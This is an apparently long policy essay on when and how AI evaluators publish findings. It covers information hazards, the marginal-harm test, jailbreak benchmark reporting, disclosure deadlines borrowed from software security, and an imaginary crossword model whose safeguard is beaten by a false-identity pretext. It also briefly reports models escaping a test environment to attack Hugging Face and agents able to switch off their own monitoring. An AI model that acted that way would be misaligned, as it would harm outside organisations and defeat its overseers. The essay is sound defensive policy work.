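A developer that remains worried can show the evaluator its most sensitive documents without handing over copies, since a government generally can't be made to release a record it doesn't hold. The evaluator's own notes would still be open to requests. In Britain, it is a criminal offence to delete them to avoid releasing information that a requester is entitled to.

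## Which details of a finding could help someone cause harm?

British, American and European law all let a government withhold some information because its release would be dangerous. An evaluator that relies on these laws has to say which details are dangerous and why. Publishing too much may help an attacker, but if the evaluator withholds too much, outsiders can't check the finding and people may not learn enough to protect themselves.

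### Instructions, pointers and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He lists more than 30 types, from weapon blueprints to spoilers. He doesn't try to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a detail an information hazard isn't enough to justify withholding it.

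The most obvious hazard in a report on an AI model is instructions that a reader could follow. Bostrom calls this a "data hazard" and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. The transcript of a successful conversation with Larch, the imaginary crossword model, would serve as instructions because a cheat could copy it word for word.

A pointer helps a reader find something without explaining how to use it. For example, Larch's score of 46 successes in 60 attempts would lead cheats to it, but they would still have to think of a request that works. Bostrom explains that pointers can matter because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and anything that narrows the search saves them time.

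A report can also draw attention to a possibility. A headline saying that AI can win the prize crossword may give the idea to readers who had never thought of cheating, and may persuade others who had doubted that it would work. According to Bostrom, merely showing that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will manage it.

Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If an evaluator published safeguard scores for nine models and withheld the tenth as too dangerous to release, people looking for a weak model would know which one to try. The evaluator could avoid this by withholding the same kind of detail for every model.

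### The test of marginal harm

An evaluator can ask what a detail would let a reader do that public sources don't already allow, and compare this with what defenders would gain. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI systems, asks a similar question about its jailbreak benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that "merely documents a weakness" from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

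Suppose cheats on a popular forum have been sharing the pretext about working for the newspaper for months. If the evaluator published it, cheats would learn almost nothing, and the crossword editor, who doesn't read the forum, could change the rules. But if only the evaluator's testers knew the pretext, publishing it would give every cheat a new method, and the evaluator could warn the editor privately instead.

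For this test, information should count as "public" only if the most likely wrongdoer could find it in a reasonable time. Bostrom warns that discussing an idea can do harm even when the idea is already in print. A patient expert might be able to piece together a procedure from 20 obscure papers. If an evaluator collected the steps, put them in order and confirmed that they worked, it would be helping people who could never have done that themselves.

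Details that are harmless separately can also help someone cause harm when combined. If the evaluator names the model Larch in March without describing its weakness, and describes the weakness in June without naming the model, a reader may connect the two reports. The evaluator therefore has to check each report against what it and the developer have already published.

Publishing the details of a finding helps defenders more when the evaluator can't reach them privately. For example, an evaluator can't write to every company that runs a vulnerable program. A model's developer can get every detail privately, so publishing the details does little to help it repair the model, though it may give the developer a stronger reason to do so.

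These are usually rough estimates. Maple and colleagues judged their material by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm, because nobody can recall results after publication. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it was reversible, whether the content had a lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether those attackers lacked information or materials. This caution makes sense when the worst outcome is an epidemic, but on its own it would justify withholding almost anything about weapons. The severity of an outcome is no reason to withhold a detail that doesn't bring anyone closer to causing it.

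### Three subjects and five levels of detail

The test's results differ between findings about biology and chemistry, findings about hacking ability and findings about weak safeguards. The table applies the test to the five levels of detail from the crossword example. It covers only whether a detail could help someone cause harm, not commercial secrets or the risk that developers will train on the questions.

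| Level of detail | Biology and chemistry | Hacking ability | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| A conclusion in words | Publish | Publish | Usually publish |
| Summary scores | Publish totals, but take care with scores for particular dangerous steps | Publish | Usually publish, but consider waiting if the weakness is new and easy to exploit |
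| Methods and kinds of task | Publish the design of the test, without naming sensitive agents or techniques | Publish for simulated systems | Give only the broad type of attack until the developer has repaired the fault |
| Tasks, prompts and transcripts | Withhold, apart from redacted examples | Often safe for invented systems, but withhold working attacks on real ones until there is a fix | Withhold until the repair, and for longer if the attack works on other models |

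In biology and chemistry, the most dangerous part of a test is often the marking scheme. A set of hard questions about making a weapon, with answers checked by experts, would be close to a manual. It would also stay dangerous, because a pathogen can't be patched the way software can. Few defenders need that much detail, and governments can brief them privately. Publishing a total score, such as 70% on a biology test, is much safer because it doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

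Evaluators can usually publish hacking findings in more detail. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, isn't a copy of a real network, so describing its 32 steps reveals less than describing the same steps against a real company. There are also many more defenders against hacking, and most of them can act on what they read. But if a model finds an unknown flaw in real software, publishing the details would help attackers until the software's maintainers had fixed it, and even then some users take months to install the fix. The next section covers how long an evaluator should wait.

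Safeguard weaknesses are hard to describe without giving away the attack, because it may consist of ordinary language, like the claim to work for the newspaper. Larch's evaluator would have to publish only the scores, or add only that the attack involved a false identity. An attack may also work on other companies' models. If the model is open-weight, people may already have copies that the developer cannot fix.

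The score itself is less dangerous than it looks, because people can test several models on their own. If a safeguard fails within minutes, knowing which model is weakest saves an attacker only minutes. It saves more time when breaking a model takes an expert several hours, as AISI found with some newer ones, so an evaluator then has more reason to delay a score that would single out one model.

### STREAM and the use of attestations

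For biology and chemistry, there is already a detailed standard for what to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it mainly for the reports that developers publish with their models. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society groups. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the test's designers built and marked it
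- how the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance
- the model's results
- the results of people, or another comparison
- how the evaluators interpreted the results

Reports get one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. For example, a developer gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also says how many times it ran the test. Other criteria cover who wrote the marking scheme, which safeguards were active, what result would have changed the conclusion and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. These details would probably not help anyone make a weapon, so an evaluator could hardly withhold them as dangerous.

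The most delicate requirement is that the report include at least one question and a sample answer. The developer may black out major parts as long as readers can still tell how difficult the task is. In their example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but they give the approximate length of the missing passages and put the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Similarly, Larch's evaluator could print: "Clue: removed. Answer: removed, nine letters. This clue was harder than 54% of the clues in the test."

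If a required detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The developer then loses no points for leaving out the detail. This is a form of the attestation described earlier.

A government institute can't be the independent body for a report it wrote itself. It could ask a counterpart in another country, or a few outside scientists with security clearance, to review the confidential material. Their statement would have to be specific to be very useful. For example, "We read all 50 questions and agree that they test practical laboratory skills" is far more informative than "We reviewed the confidential material".

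McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could score full marks for a bad test if it described the test honestly. The first version covers only benchmarks, and they warn that meeting it is not enough for expert probing or human uplift studies. They think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy, but the rules on sensitive details would need more thought there, since a flaw that is dangerous today may be harmless once it is fixed.

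### What MLCommons pools and withholds

The MLCommons benchmark shows how an evaluator can report on safeguards without publishing the attacks. MLCommons gave eight open-weight systems harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap".

MLCommons published an overall grade and Resilience Gap for each system, but pooled the results for each kind of harm and each category of attack across all eight systems. It withheld the names of the specific attacks, the rewritten requests and the code. It published its marking rules and the error rate of its automated marker, but not the marker's prompts and settings. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the complete evidence under controlled conditions, and a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons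 carried out the attacks.

Most of this fits the marginal-harm test. Readers learn that role-play was among the most effective types of attack, which anyone who has tried to break a chatbot probably knows, but they don't get a request that works. However, because the results are pooled, a charity choosing a system for a helpline can't tell which of the eight gives the worst answers about self-harm. Pooling also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can still see which system had the largest overall gap.

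Accuracy, as well as danger, was a reason for pooling. Maple and colleagues say they withheld each system's results for particular harms because the automated marker made too many errors and they could not yet calculate a proper margin of error. They plan to publish these results when the benchmark is more accurate. They expect to include results for child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them the figures would help organisations that respond to it. For indiscriminate weapons, however, they expect pooled results to remain the most detailed they publish.

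A government evaluator should also distinguish between withholding a score because the test is inaccurate and withholding it because the score is dangerous. It can improve an inaccurate test and publish the new score, but a more accurate version of a dangerous score may be even more dangerous.

### A biology trial that reported its results in full

Even human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, can be reported in great detail. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off.

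Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

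These results are weak evidence that AI gave little help. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success because so few people finished the core tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Readers can judge this because the paper gives the numbers, the definition of success for each task, the models used and the participants' backgrounds. Hong and colleagues also released their analysis plan and code.

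The researchers could publish so much because they had removed most of the danger from the experiment. Participants worked with a harmless virus and cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that didn't combine into a single procedure. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication after considering the risks.

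The public data and code listed in the paper don't include the participants' conversations with the models. Privacy could be reason enough to leave them out, but they may also fail the marginal-harm test, because they would contain practical advice from unfiltered models and show which questions produced the most useful answers. The paper does describe general patterns that would be little help to a wrongdoer, such as the models' frequent mistakes in choosing genetic material. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, so a good deal of practical help was already public.

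An evaluator that wants to publish should therefore plan for publication while designing the test. If it uses harmless substitutes, it can publish much more about what happened, though the result is less direct evidence about the dangerous task. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't show whether participants could have completed a whole project, because participants did the steps separately.

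### Training to the test

Evaluators also withhold questions because developers can train on them. Suppose Larch's evaluator publishes its ten puzzles and all 60 conversations, and the developer trains the next model to refuse those requests. When the evaluator repeats the 60 old attempts, the new model never gives away the solution, so anyone who saw only this result would think the safeguard worked. But when the evaluator uses ten new puzzles and different pretexts, the model gives away the solution in 40 of 60 attempts.

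Maple and colleagues make this argument for keeping their attacks private. MLCommons also runs a general safety benchmark with more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. A division like this can help catch a developer that trains on the test, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

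Developers could train a model to memorise test questions and answers, which is a good reason to hide the current ones but a much weaker reason to hide methods. A developer can't raise a model's score by training it on the number of questions, the markers' qualifications or the margin of error. If a developer learns that the evaluator uses role-play attacks and trains its model to resist all kinds of them, it has improved the safeguard, as the evaluator wanted.

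Some methods, such as the exact wording of an attack or the instructions for an automated marker, are so specific that they are almost test questions. A developer with the marker's instructions could train its model to write answers that pass without being any safer. MLCommons has a reasonable case for withholding such details, but it still published its marking rules and error rates. AISI and CAISI have also described private tests without printing the questions. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 decision to keep its methods confidential therefore went further than this argument justifies.

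The argument also depends on nobody having seen the questions. A developer that runs the model on its own servers during a test may be able to record the questions. Once an evaluator stops using a set of questions, it no longer has this reason to keep them secret and could release them, unless they are dangerous in themselves.

### The H5N1 papers

A similar dispute among biologists in 2011 and 2012 shows why redaction can be difficult in practice. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

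Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Leaving them out would not have undone the attention the work had already drawn, since Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September and newspapers around the world were now covering the story.

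In February 2012, flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both H5N1 papers in full after a delay. A major problem with redaction was that no system existed for deciding who should receive the missing details, or for stopping those people from passing them on. Countries where the virus was circulating also had a strong claim to the information, because they could look for the same mutations in samples from birds and people.

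The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and that knowing the mutations might improve monitoring of flu outbreaks. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had believed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

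The reversal doesn't prove that the board's first advice was foolish, and a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed its publication. Under the marginal-harm test, the estimated harm had fallen and the estimated benefit to defenders had risen. The board's first recommendation also relied on a private channel that nobody had built. An AI evaluator that plans to share details only with defenders should decide who they are, and how they will receive and protect the information, before it has an urgent finding to send.

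Redaction should be easier for many AI findings than for the flu research. The mutations were a large part of what the flu scientists had discovered, and health officials in many countries could use them. But a hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers can learn this from a score and a description of the test, without seeing the prompts that produced the answers.

### When a "hazard" is only embarrassing

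The term "information hazard" is broad enough to cover almost any reason for secrecy. Bostrom's list includes an "embarrassment hazard", the risk that releasing embarrassing facts will distress someone or damage their reputation. He was cataloguing ways information can hurt people, not proposing reasons for censorship. But a developer with a bad score, or a government that has praised the developer, could use the term to present an embarrassing result as a dangerous one.

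Companies in other industries have also been tempted to withhold damaging findings. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A company in that position today might sincerely argue that publishing the data would alarm patients. The marginal-harm test helps here because it depends on what someone could do with the information. Patients could stop taking the drug or ask for a different one, which is a good reason to publish.

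An evaluator can apply the same check by writing down, for each detail it withholds, who could use it and what they could then do. For example, it might write that a cheat could copy this request and get Saturday's solution. Lost confidence in Larch would not count as a danger. If the evaluator is withholding a detail to protect a trade secret or keep its test questions fresh, it should say so, because those reasons need different evidence and may stop applying at different times.

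The evaluator can also decide what to withhold before it sees the results. If it has said in advance that it will publish total scores and withhold prompts, a developer can't easily persuade it to withhold a bad total by calling it dangerous. For the same reason, it should treat similar findings alike. CAISI has published hacking scores for Chinese models and some American ones. If it refused to release the same sort of score for a new American model, it would have to explain what made that score more dangerous.

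An outsider who has read the withheld passages can then confirm that the stated reason fits them. This check is stronger if the outsider has no stake in the result. In the biology trial, two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. No sign suggests that this affected the paper, which openly reports its weaknesses, but a government evaluator could avoid the question by keeping developers' representatives off such a panel. The evaluator's written policy should specify who settles disputes over a claimed hazard.

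Avoiding embarrassment is occasionally a fair reason for privacy. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. It found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee decided to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings. Evaluators might likewise argue less freely about a model if they expected every remark to be published. An institute can keep those discussions private and still report, as STREAM recommends, that its staff disagreed about how to interpret a result.

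## When should a finding be released?

Some details of a finding are dangerous only until the fault is fixed, so an evaluator has to choose a date as well as a level of detail. Suppose an evaluator finishes testing Larch, the imaginary crossword model, three weeks before it goes on sale, and finds that beginners got round the safeguard in 46 of 60 attempts. The evaluator could publish this result immediately, on the day Larch goes on sale, once the developer has repaired the safeguard, after a fixed deadline, or in a yearly digest.

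| Date | Users | Defenders, such as the newspaper | Attackers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Can decide before they start relying on the model, though the final version may differ | Get time to prepare | Can't use the model yet | Loses the secrecy of its launch, and has little time for repairs |
| Release day | Have the result when most of them are choosing | Have to react quickly | Can try the weakness at once | Gets bad publicity at the worst moment |
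| After a fix | Use a weak product without knowing it | Get no warning unless someone tells them privately | Learn about a weakness that mostly no longer works | Has little reason to hurry |
| After a fixed deadline | Know the result by a certain date | Can plan for that date | May learn about a weakness that still works | Has a reason to hurry |
| In a periodic digest | Often get the result too late to choose | Learn about trends | Learn mostly about old models | Shares the attention with its competitors |

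An evaluator can also publish different details on different dates. It could announce on release day that Larch's safeguard is weak, publish the scores after the repair, and later include them in a digest that compares several models.

### Deadlines in software security

People who find flaws in software have faced the same choice for decades. In coordinated disclosure, they first tell the company that can fix the flaw, and publish after a fix or a fixed deadline. (Some people use the term only for arrangements in which the company chooses the date.)

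The best-known deadlines are probably those of Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the rules, which the team last updated in July 2025. The team sends the company that makes the software a detailed technical description of the flaw and says that it will publish in 90 days. If the company releases a fix before then, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. A company can get 14 more days, but only if it commits to releasing the fix in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

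For example, if Project Zero reports a flaw on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. If the company releases a fix on 1 April, the details come out on 1 May. If it promises a fix by 13 June and delivers it, the details come out by 29 June. If it promises nothing, Project Zero publishes on 30 May, whether or not users are protected. If the company says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the report with its own assessment of the company's answer.

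Google's researchers let companies choose the date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the researchers adopted deadlines. Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline, and July 2025. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are good results, but the team that made the policy reported them, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline.

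Project Zero extended its deadlines for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. The longest delay was for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers and stayed secret for 216 days.

In July 2025 the team began to announce some information much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the company and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but withhold all technical details (Willis, 2025). The announcement is mainly for companies that build someone else's software or chips into their own products. A phone maker, for instance, can ask its chip supplier when the fix will arrive. Willis, who works on the team, called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but conceded that it might bring unwelcome attention to companies whose products aren't built into anyone else's.

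In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the new policy. One weakness is that Project Zero doesn't say how serious a flaw is when it announces one under the policy, so readers may worry too much or too little.

The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from that year, with a median time to a fix of 42 days. Only three had taken longer than 90 days. Another six flaws were past their deadlines and still unfixed, including five in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. The oldest had been open for 231 days. Including Google's own failures makes the list more credible, and a government evaluator that tested its own government's AI tools could likewise publish that government's failures. But for 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero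 didn't know when the fix had first reached a user's device, so it is too early to say that the announcements protect people sooner.

### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied how quickly companies released patches for software flaws found in the early 2000s. They concluded that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

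Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed their data, with much less clear results. It found that companies had patched flaws faster when they heard about them privately, possibly because people tend to report the worst flaws privately and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of company, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer for privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a revised model. However, it seems to have read at least the first result backwards, because a positive figure in that type of model would mean that private reports led to faster patches. The model also explained little of the variation in patch times, so it is weak evidence for either side.

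Even if publication speeds up repairs, it could cause more harm in the meantime. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or patched. Attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly. Attacks also fell when a company patched a flaw that was already public, but they rose sharply before gradually declining when it patched a previously unknown flaw. A likely reason is that attackers study patches to find the flaws, as Project Zero has seen them do, and then attack people who haven't installed the patches yet.

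Other results are less favourable to publication. According to *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, full disclosure makes attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, although it doesn't change the total number of attacks. The effect is larger when many other flaws are reported at the same time, perhaps because attackers exploit overstretched defenders. Evaluators should therefore avoid saving up unrepaired weaknesses and publishing them together.

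All of this evidence is about software, and the patch data are more than 20 years old. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of how quickly AI developers repair weak safeguards, with or without publicity.

### A simple model of the deadline

The argument about deadlines depends mainly on three quantities:

- *s*, the harm each week while the weakness is secret
- *p*, the harm each week while it is public but unrepaired
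- *R*, the number of weeks the developer takes to repair it

A weakness can cause harm even while the finding is secret, because other people can discover it. If the developer fixes the weakness within the evaluator's deadline of *D* weeks, the total harm is *sR*, where *s* is the weekly harm while the finding is secret and *R* is the number of weeks the fix takes. If the developer misses the deadline and the evaluator publishes the finding then, the total is *sD* + *p*(*R* − *D*), where *p* is the weekly harm after publication.

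Repair time also tends to grow with the deadline, since a developer with more time will usually give the work a lower priority. Suppose Larch's developer needs at least six weeks, plus half a week for every week of deadline, so that *R* = 6 + *D*/2. Suppose also that 50 people a week cheat once the weakness is public. The table gives the total number of cheats before the repair for two values of *s*. All these numbers are illustrative.

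| Deadline | Repair time | Total if 20 people a week cheat during the secret period | Total if 30 people a week do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, publish at once | 6 weeks | 300 | 300 |
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 280 | 320 |
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 240 | 360 |
| 26 weeks | 19 weeks | 380 | 570 |

If 20 people a week cheat while the finding is secret, the four-week deadline leads to four secret weeks (80 cheats) and four public weeks (200 cheats), for a total of 280. The 12-week deadline is better, with 240 cheats, because the developer finishes just in time and there are no public weeks. But if 30 people a week are already cheating, the four-week deadline is better than the 12-week one, and publishing at once is better still.

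The break-even point is 25 secret cheats a week. Each extra week of deadline adds a week of secrecy but delays the repair by only half a week, so it removes half a week of public exposure and prevents the 25 cheats that would have happened then. Beyond 12 weeks, the developer would meet the deadline anyway and more time only slows it down, so the 26-week deadline does badly in both columns.

In this model, if publication makes attacks more frequent and the developer works at the same speed whatever the deadline, a longer deadline never does more harm than a shorter one. The case for a short deadline therefore depends heavily on whether developers work faster to meet it. It also depends on what defenders do. If the crossword editor reads the report and changes the rules, there might be only 10 cheats a week after publication instead of 50. Publishing at once would then lead to 60 cheats in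 total, far fewer than any other option in the table.

The model covers only one weakness. If an evaluator enforces its first deadline, the next developer will take the evaluator's deadlines more seriously, which is a reason to be a little stricter than would seem best from the numbers for a single case.

### Where AI differs from software

An AI evaluator should be more willing than Project Zero to keep an attack secret after the deadline, and publish the scores without it. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because it usually publishes only one part of what an attack would need, and turning that part into a reliable attack takes a lot of skill. But anyone who reads a jailbreak written in ordinary language, such as the pretext that works on Larch, can use it right away.

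AI developers often can't remove a flaw completely, though software companies often can. Larch's developer might train it to reject claims to work for the newspaper, only for a cheat to succeed by claiming to be the setter's husband. An evaluator that waited for a complete repair might never publish. It could instead agree with the developer at the start what would count as a repair, such as no more than 3 successes in 60 attempts with new pretexts. If the figure was still 12 in 60 at the deadline, the evaluator would publish the scores from before and after the attempted repair, so that readers could see the improvement and the remaining problem.

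A model can have a dangerous ability without being faulty, as when two OpenAI models took over AISI's simulated company network. A developer can restrict who may use such an ability, but most of the repairs fall to others, such as a hospital that has to replace its old servers. They can't start until they know about the ability, so keeping it secret for long has little benefit. If the test turned up a specific flaw in real software, the evaluator should report that flaw privately, with its own deadline. It can publish the general finding on or before the model's release day.

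One weakness may also affect several developers. If the newspaper pretext works on Larch and on four competing models, publishing it as soon as one developer has repaired its model would expose the other four. The evaluator could tell all five developers on the same day and give them the same deadline, though some may work more slowly than others. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the time a company took to release a patch was related to how many other companies shared the flaw, including companies in different markets. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

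### A timetable for a closed model

A closed model runs on its developer's own servers, so a repair can reach every user at once without anyone installing anything. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to copy Project Zero's extra 30 days, provided that the developer also repairs or withdraws any older versions with the same weakness. Here is a possible timetable for Larch, with a 45-day deadline.

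| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the developer the scores and all 60 conversations, together with the deadline and the definition of a repair. It privately tells the newspaper which pretext works. |
| 21 | Larch goes on sale. The evaluator announces that it has tested the model and reported a weakness in the crossword safeguard, which the developer has not yet repaired. |
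| 33 | The developer says it has repaired the safeguard. The evaluator starts 60 new attempts, of which 2 succeed. |
| 40 | The evaluator publishes the scores from before and after the repair, and describes the type of attack. |
| 45 | If there is still no repair, the evaluator publishes the original scores and says only that the attack involves a false identity. |

The announcement on day 21 resembles Project Zero's early notices. It gives buyers a reason to ask the developer about the safeguard, but cheats also learn from it that Larch is worth trying. If the weakness were much harder to find, or the harm much worse than cheating at crosswords, the evaluator could announce only that it had tested Larch and would publish a report by day 45.

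The dates can move earlier or later. If the developer repairs the safeguard before day 21, the evaluator can publish the full report on release day. If the developer needs more time, it can have one extension of up to 14 days, provided it commits to a date. If cheats start using the pretext before the repair, the evaluator should warn the public within a week, because secrecy no longer protects anyone. A developer with a contractual right to a longer delay could insist on it, so the evaluator needs to settle these periods before testing starts.

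If the developer replies that helping people with crosswords is harmless and that it doesn't plan to change anything, the evaluator has no fix to wait for and can publish its scores on release day, along with the developer's reasons. It might still keep the pretext private until the newspaper has changed its rules.

### A timetable for an open-weight model

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall or repair their copies, so it can fix a weakness for everyone only before the release. Suppose Larch's developer plans to let anyone download the model on day 21.

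| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the developer its findings and recommends delaying the download until the safeguard is stronger. |
| 7 | The developer decides not to delay. The evaluator privately tells the newspaper which pretext works. It also gives details to companies that plan to run Larch for their customers, so that they can add their own filters. |
| 14 | The evaluator publishes its conclusion and scores. |
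| 21 | The developer releases the weights. |
| 51 | The evaluator describes the type of attack, whether or not the developer has released an improved version. |

The evaluator publishes a week before the model can be downloaded because defenders can use the warning and cheats don't yet have the model. AISI and CAISI did something similar with Kimi K3, but gave only four days' warning. Their results were about hacking ability, and anyone with old systems to replace would have benefited from several more weeks.

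If the evaluator discovers the weakness after people have downloaded the model, it should tell the newspaper and the hosting companies straight away and publish its conclusion about a week later. Waiting for the developer to release an improved version would protect only the customers of companies that switch to it, and a cheat would keep the old one. The improved version might even help him, because he could compare the two to work out what the developer had changed, as attackers do with software patches.

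In the timing model, the repair time for an open-weight model is infinite, so the weekly harm can fall only if defenders protect themselves. The newspaper could do so fairly quickly by changing its rules. If the danger were a biological weapon, defenders might need years, and the evaluator might never be able to publish the conversations.

### Models that the public can't use

If Larch's developer cancels it before release because of the test results, no customer needs a warning, and the company has a strong case for keeping its plans private. The finding may still be useful to others, because competitors often build equally capable models within months. The evaluator could include it in its next digest without naming the model or its developer: "We tested one model this year that its developer did not release. Beginners could get round its crossword safeguard in most attempts." Naming a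 company that responded sensibly to a bad result could discourage others from doing the same.

A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. An evaluator that always waits for release day would publish nothing about a model that is never released. But internal models can still harm people outside the company. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In such a case, the evaluator should immediately tell the organisation under attack.

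For less urgent problems, Charnock and colleagues suggest that a senior employee responsible for safety review the findings first. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the company's board or a similar body and, if that failed, to a government. Charnock and colleagues also recommend a new investigation after any serious incident or major change, so that the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled report.

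When a government evaluator finds a problem with an internal model, the deadline for publishing could run from the day the evaluator tells the company. If it told a company on 1 March that the company's agents could switch off their own monitoring, it would publish that conclusion by 15 April. Instructions for avoiding the monitoring would be of little use to outsiders, but the company's own agents might read them online, so the evaluator would have to be careful about how much detail it published.

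### Short launch cycles

GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale roughly 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day deadline starting on the first model's release day would have expired about two weeks after its successor came out. This is the main reason for giving Larch's developer only 45 days.

Even a delay of a few weeks matters when new models come out this quickly. By the time AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the time before the next model had already passed, and customers who signed a contract in the first week had done so without seeing the results. AISI was much faster with Claude Mythos Preview, so quick reporting is possible, at least for some tests.

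An evaluator that gets a model before its release can write most of the report before release day and leave gaps for the last results. If it can't finish in time, it can publish a paragraph on release day with its main conclusion and the date of the full report. Rushing the full report is risky because an error in a widely quoted score is hard to correct, so the evaluator could reasonably publish a conclusion in words first and take two more weeks to check the numbers.

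Results still have some value after a newer model has replaced the one tested. Many businesses keep using an older model because they have built software around it, and people can keep using copies of open-weight models indefinitely. But the report has to state exactly which version the evaluator tested, or readers may assume that the result applies to the new one. Where possible, the evaluator should also repeat its main tests on the new model to find out whether it has the same weaknesses.

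A new version shouldn't restart the deadline for an old weakness. If Larch 2 comes out on day 40 with the same faulty safeguard, the evaluator should still publish on day 45. Otherwise, a developer that launched a new version every six weeks would never reach a deadline.

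## Does publication change what developers, buyers and investors do?

How much an evaluator publishes, and when, matters only if somebody acts on it. A developer might fix a fault to avoid bad publicity, a customer might choose another model, or an investor might decide the company is worth less. Researchers have counted developers' public responses to evaluators' findings, but hardly anyone seems to have studied how customers and investors respond. The best evidence on how they might behave comes from studies of restaurants, hospitals and banks.

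### How often do developers respond in public?

The most thorough count appears to be the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

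Most of these findings didn't call for a response from a particular company. The researchers kept 211 that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no adequate public response from the company.

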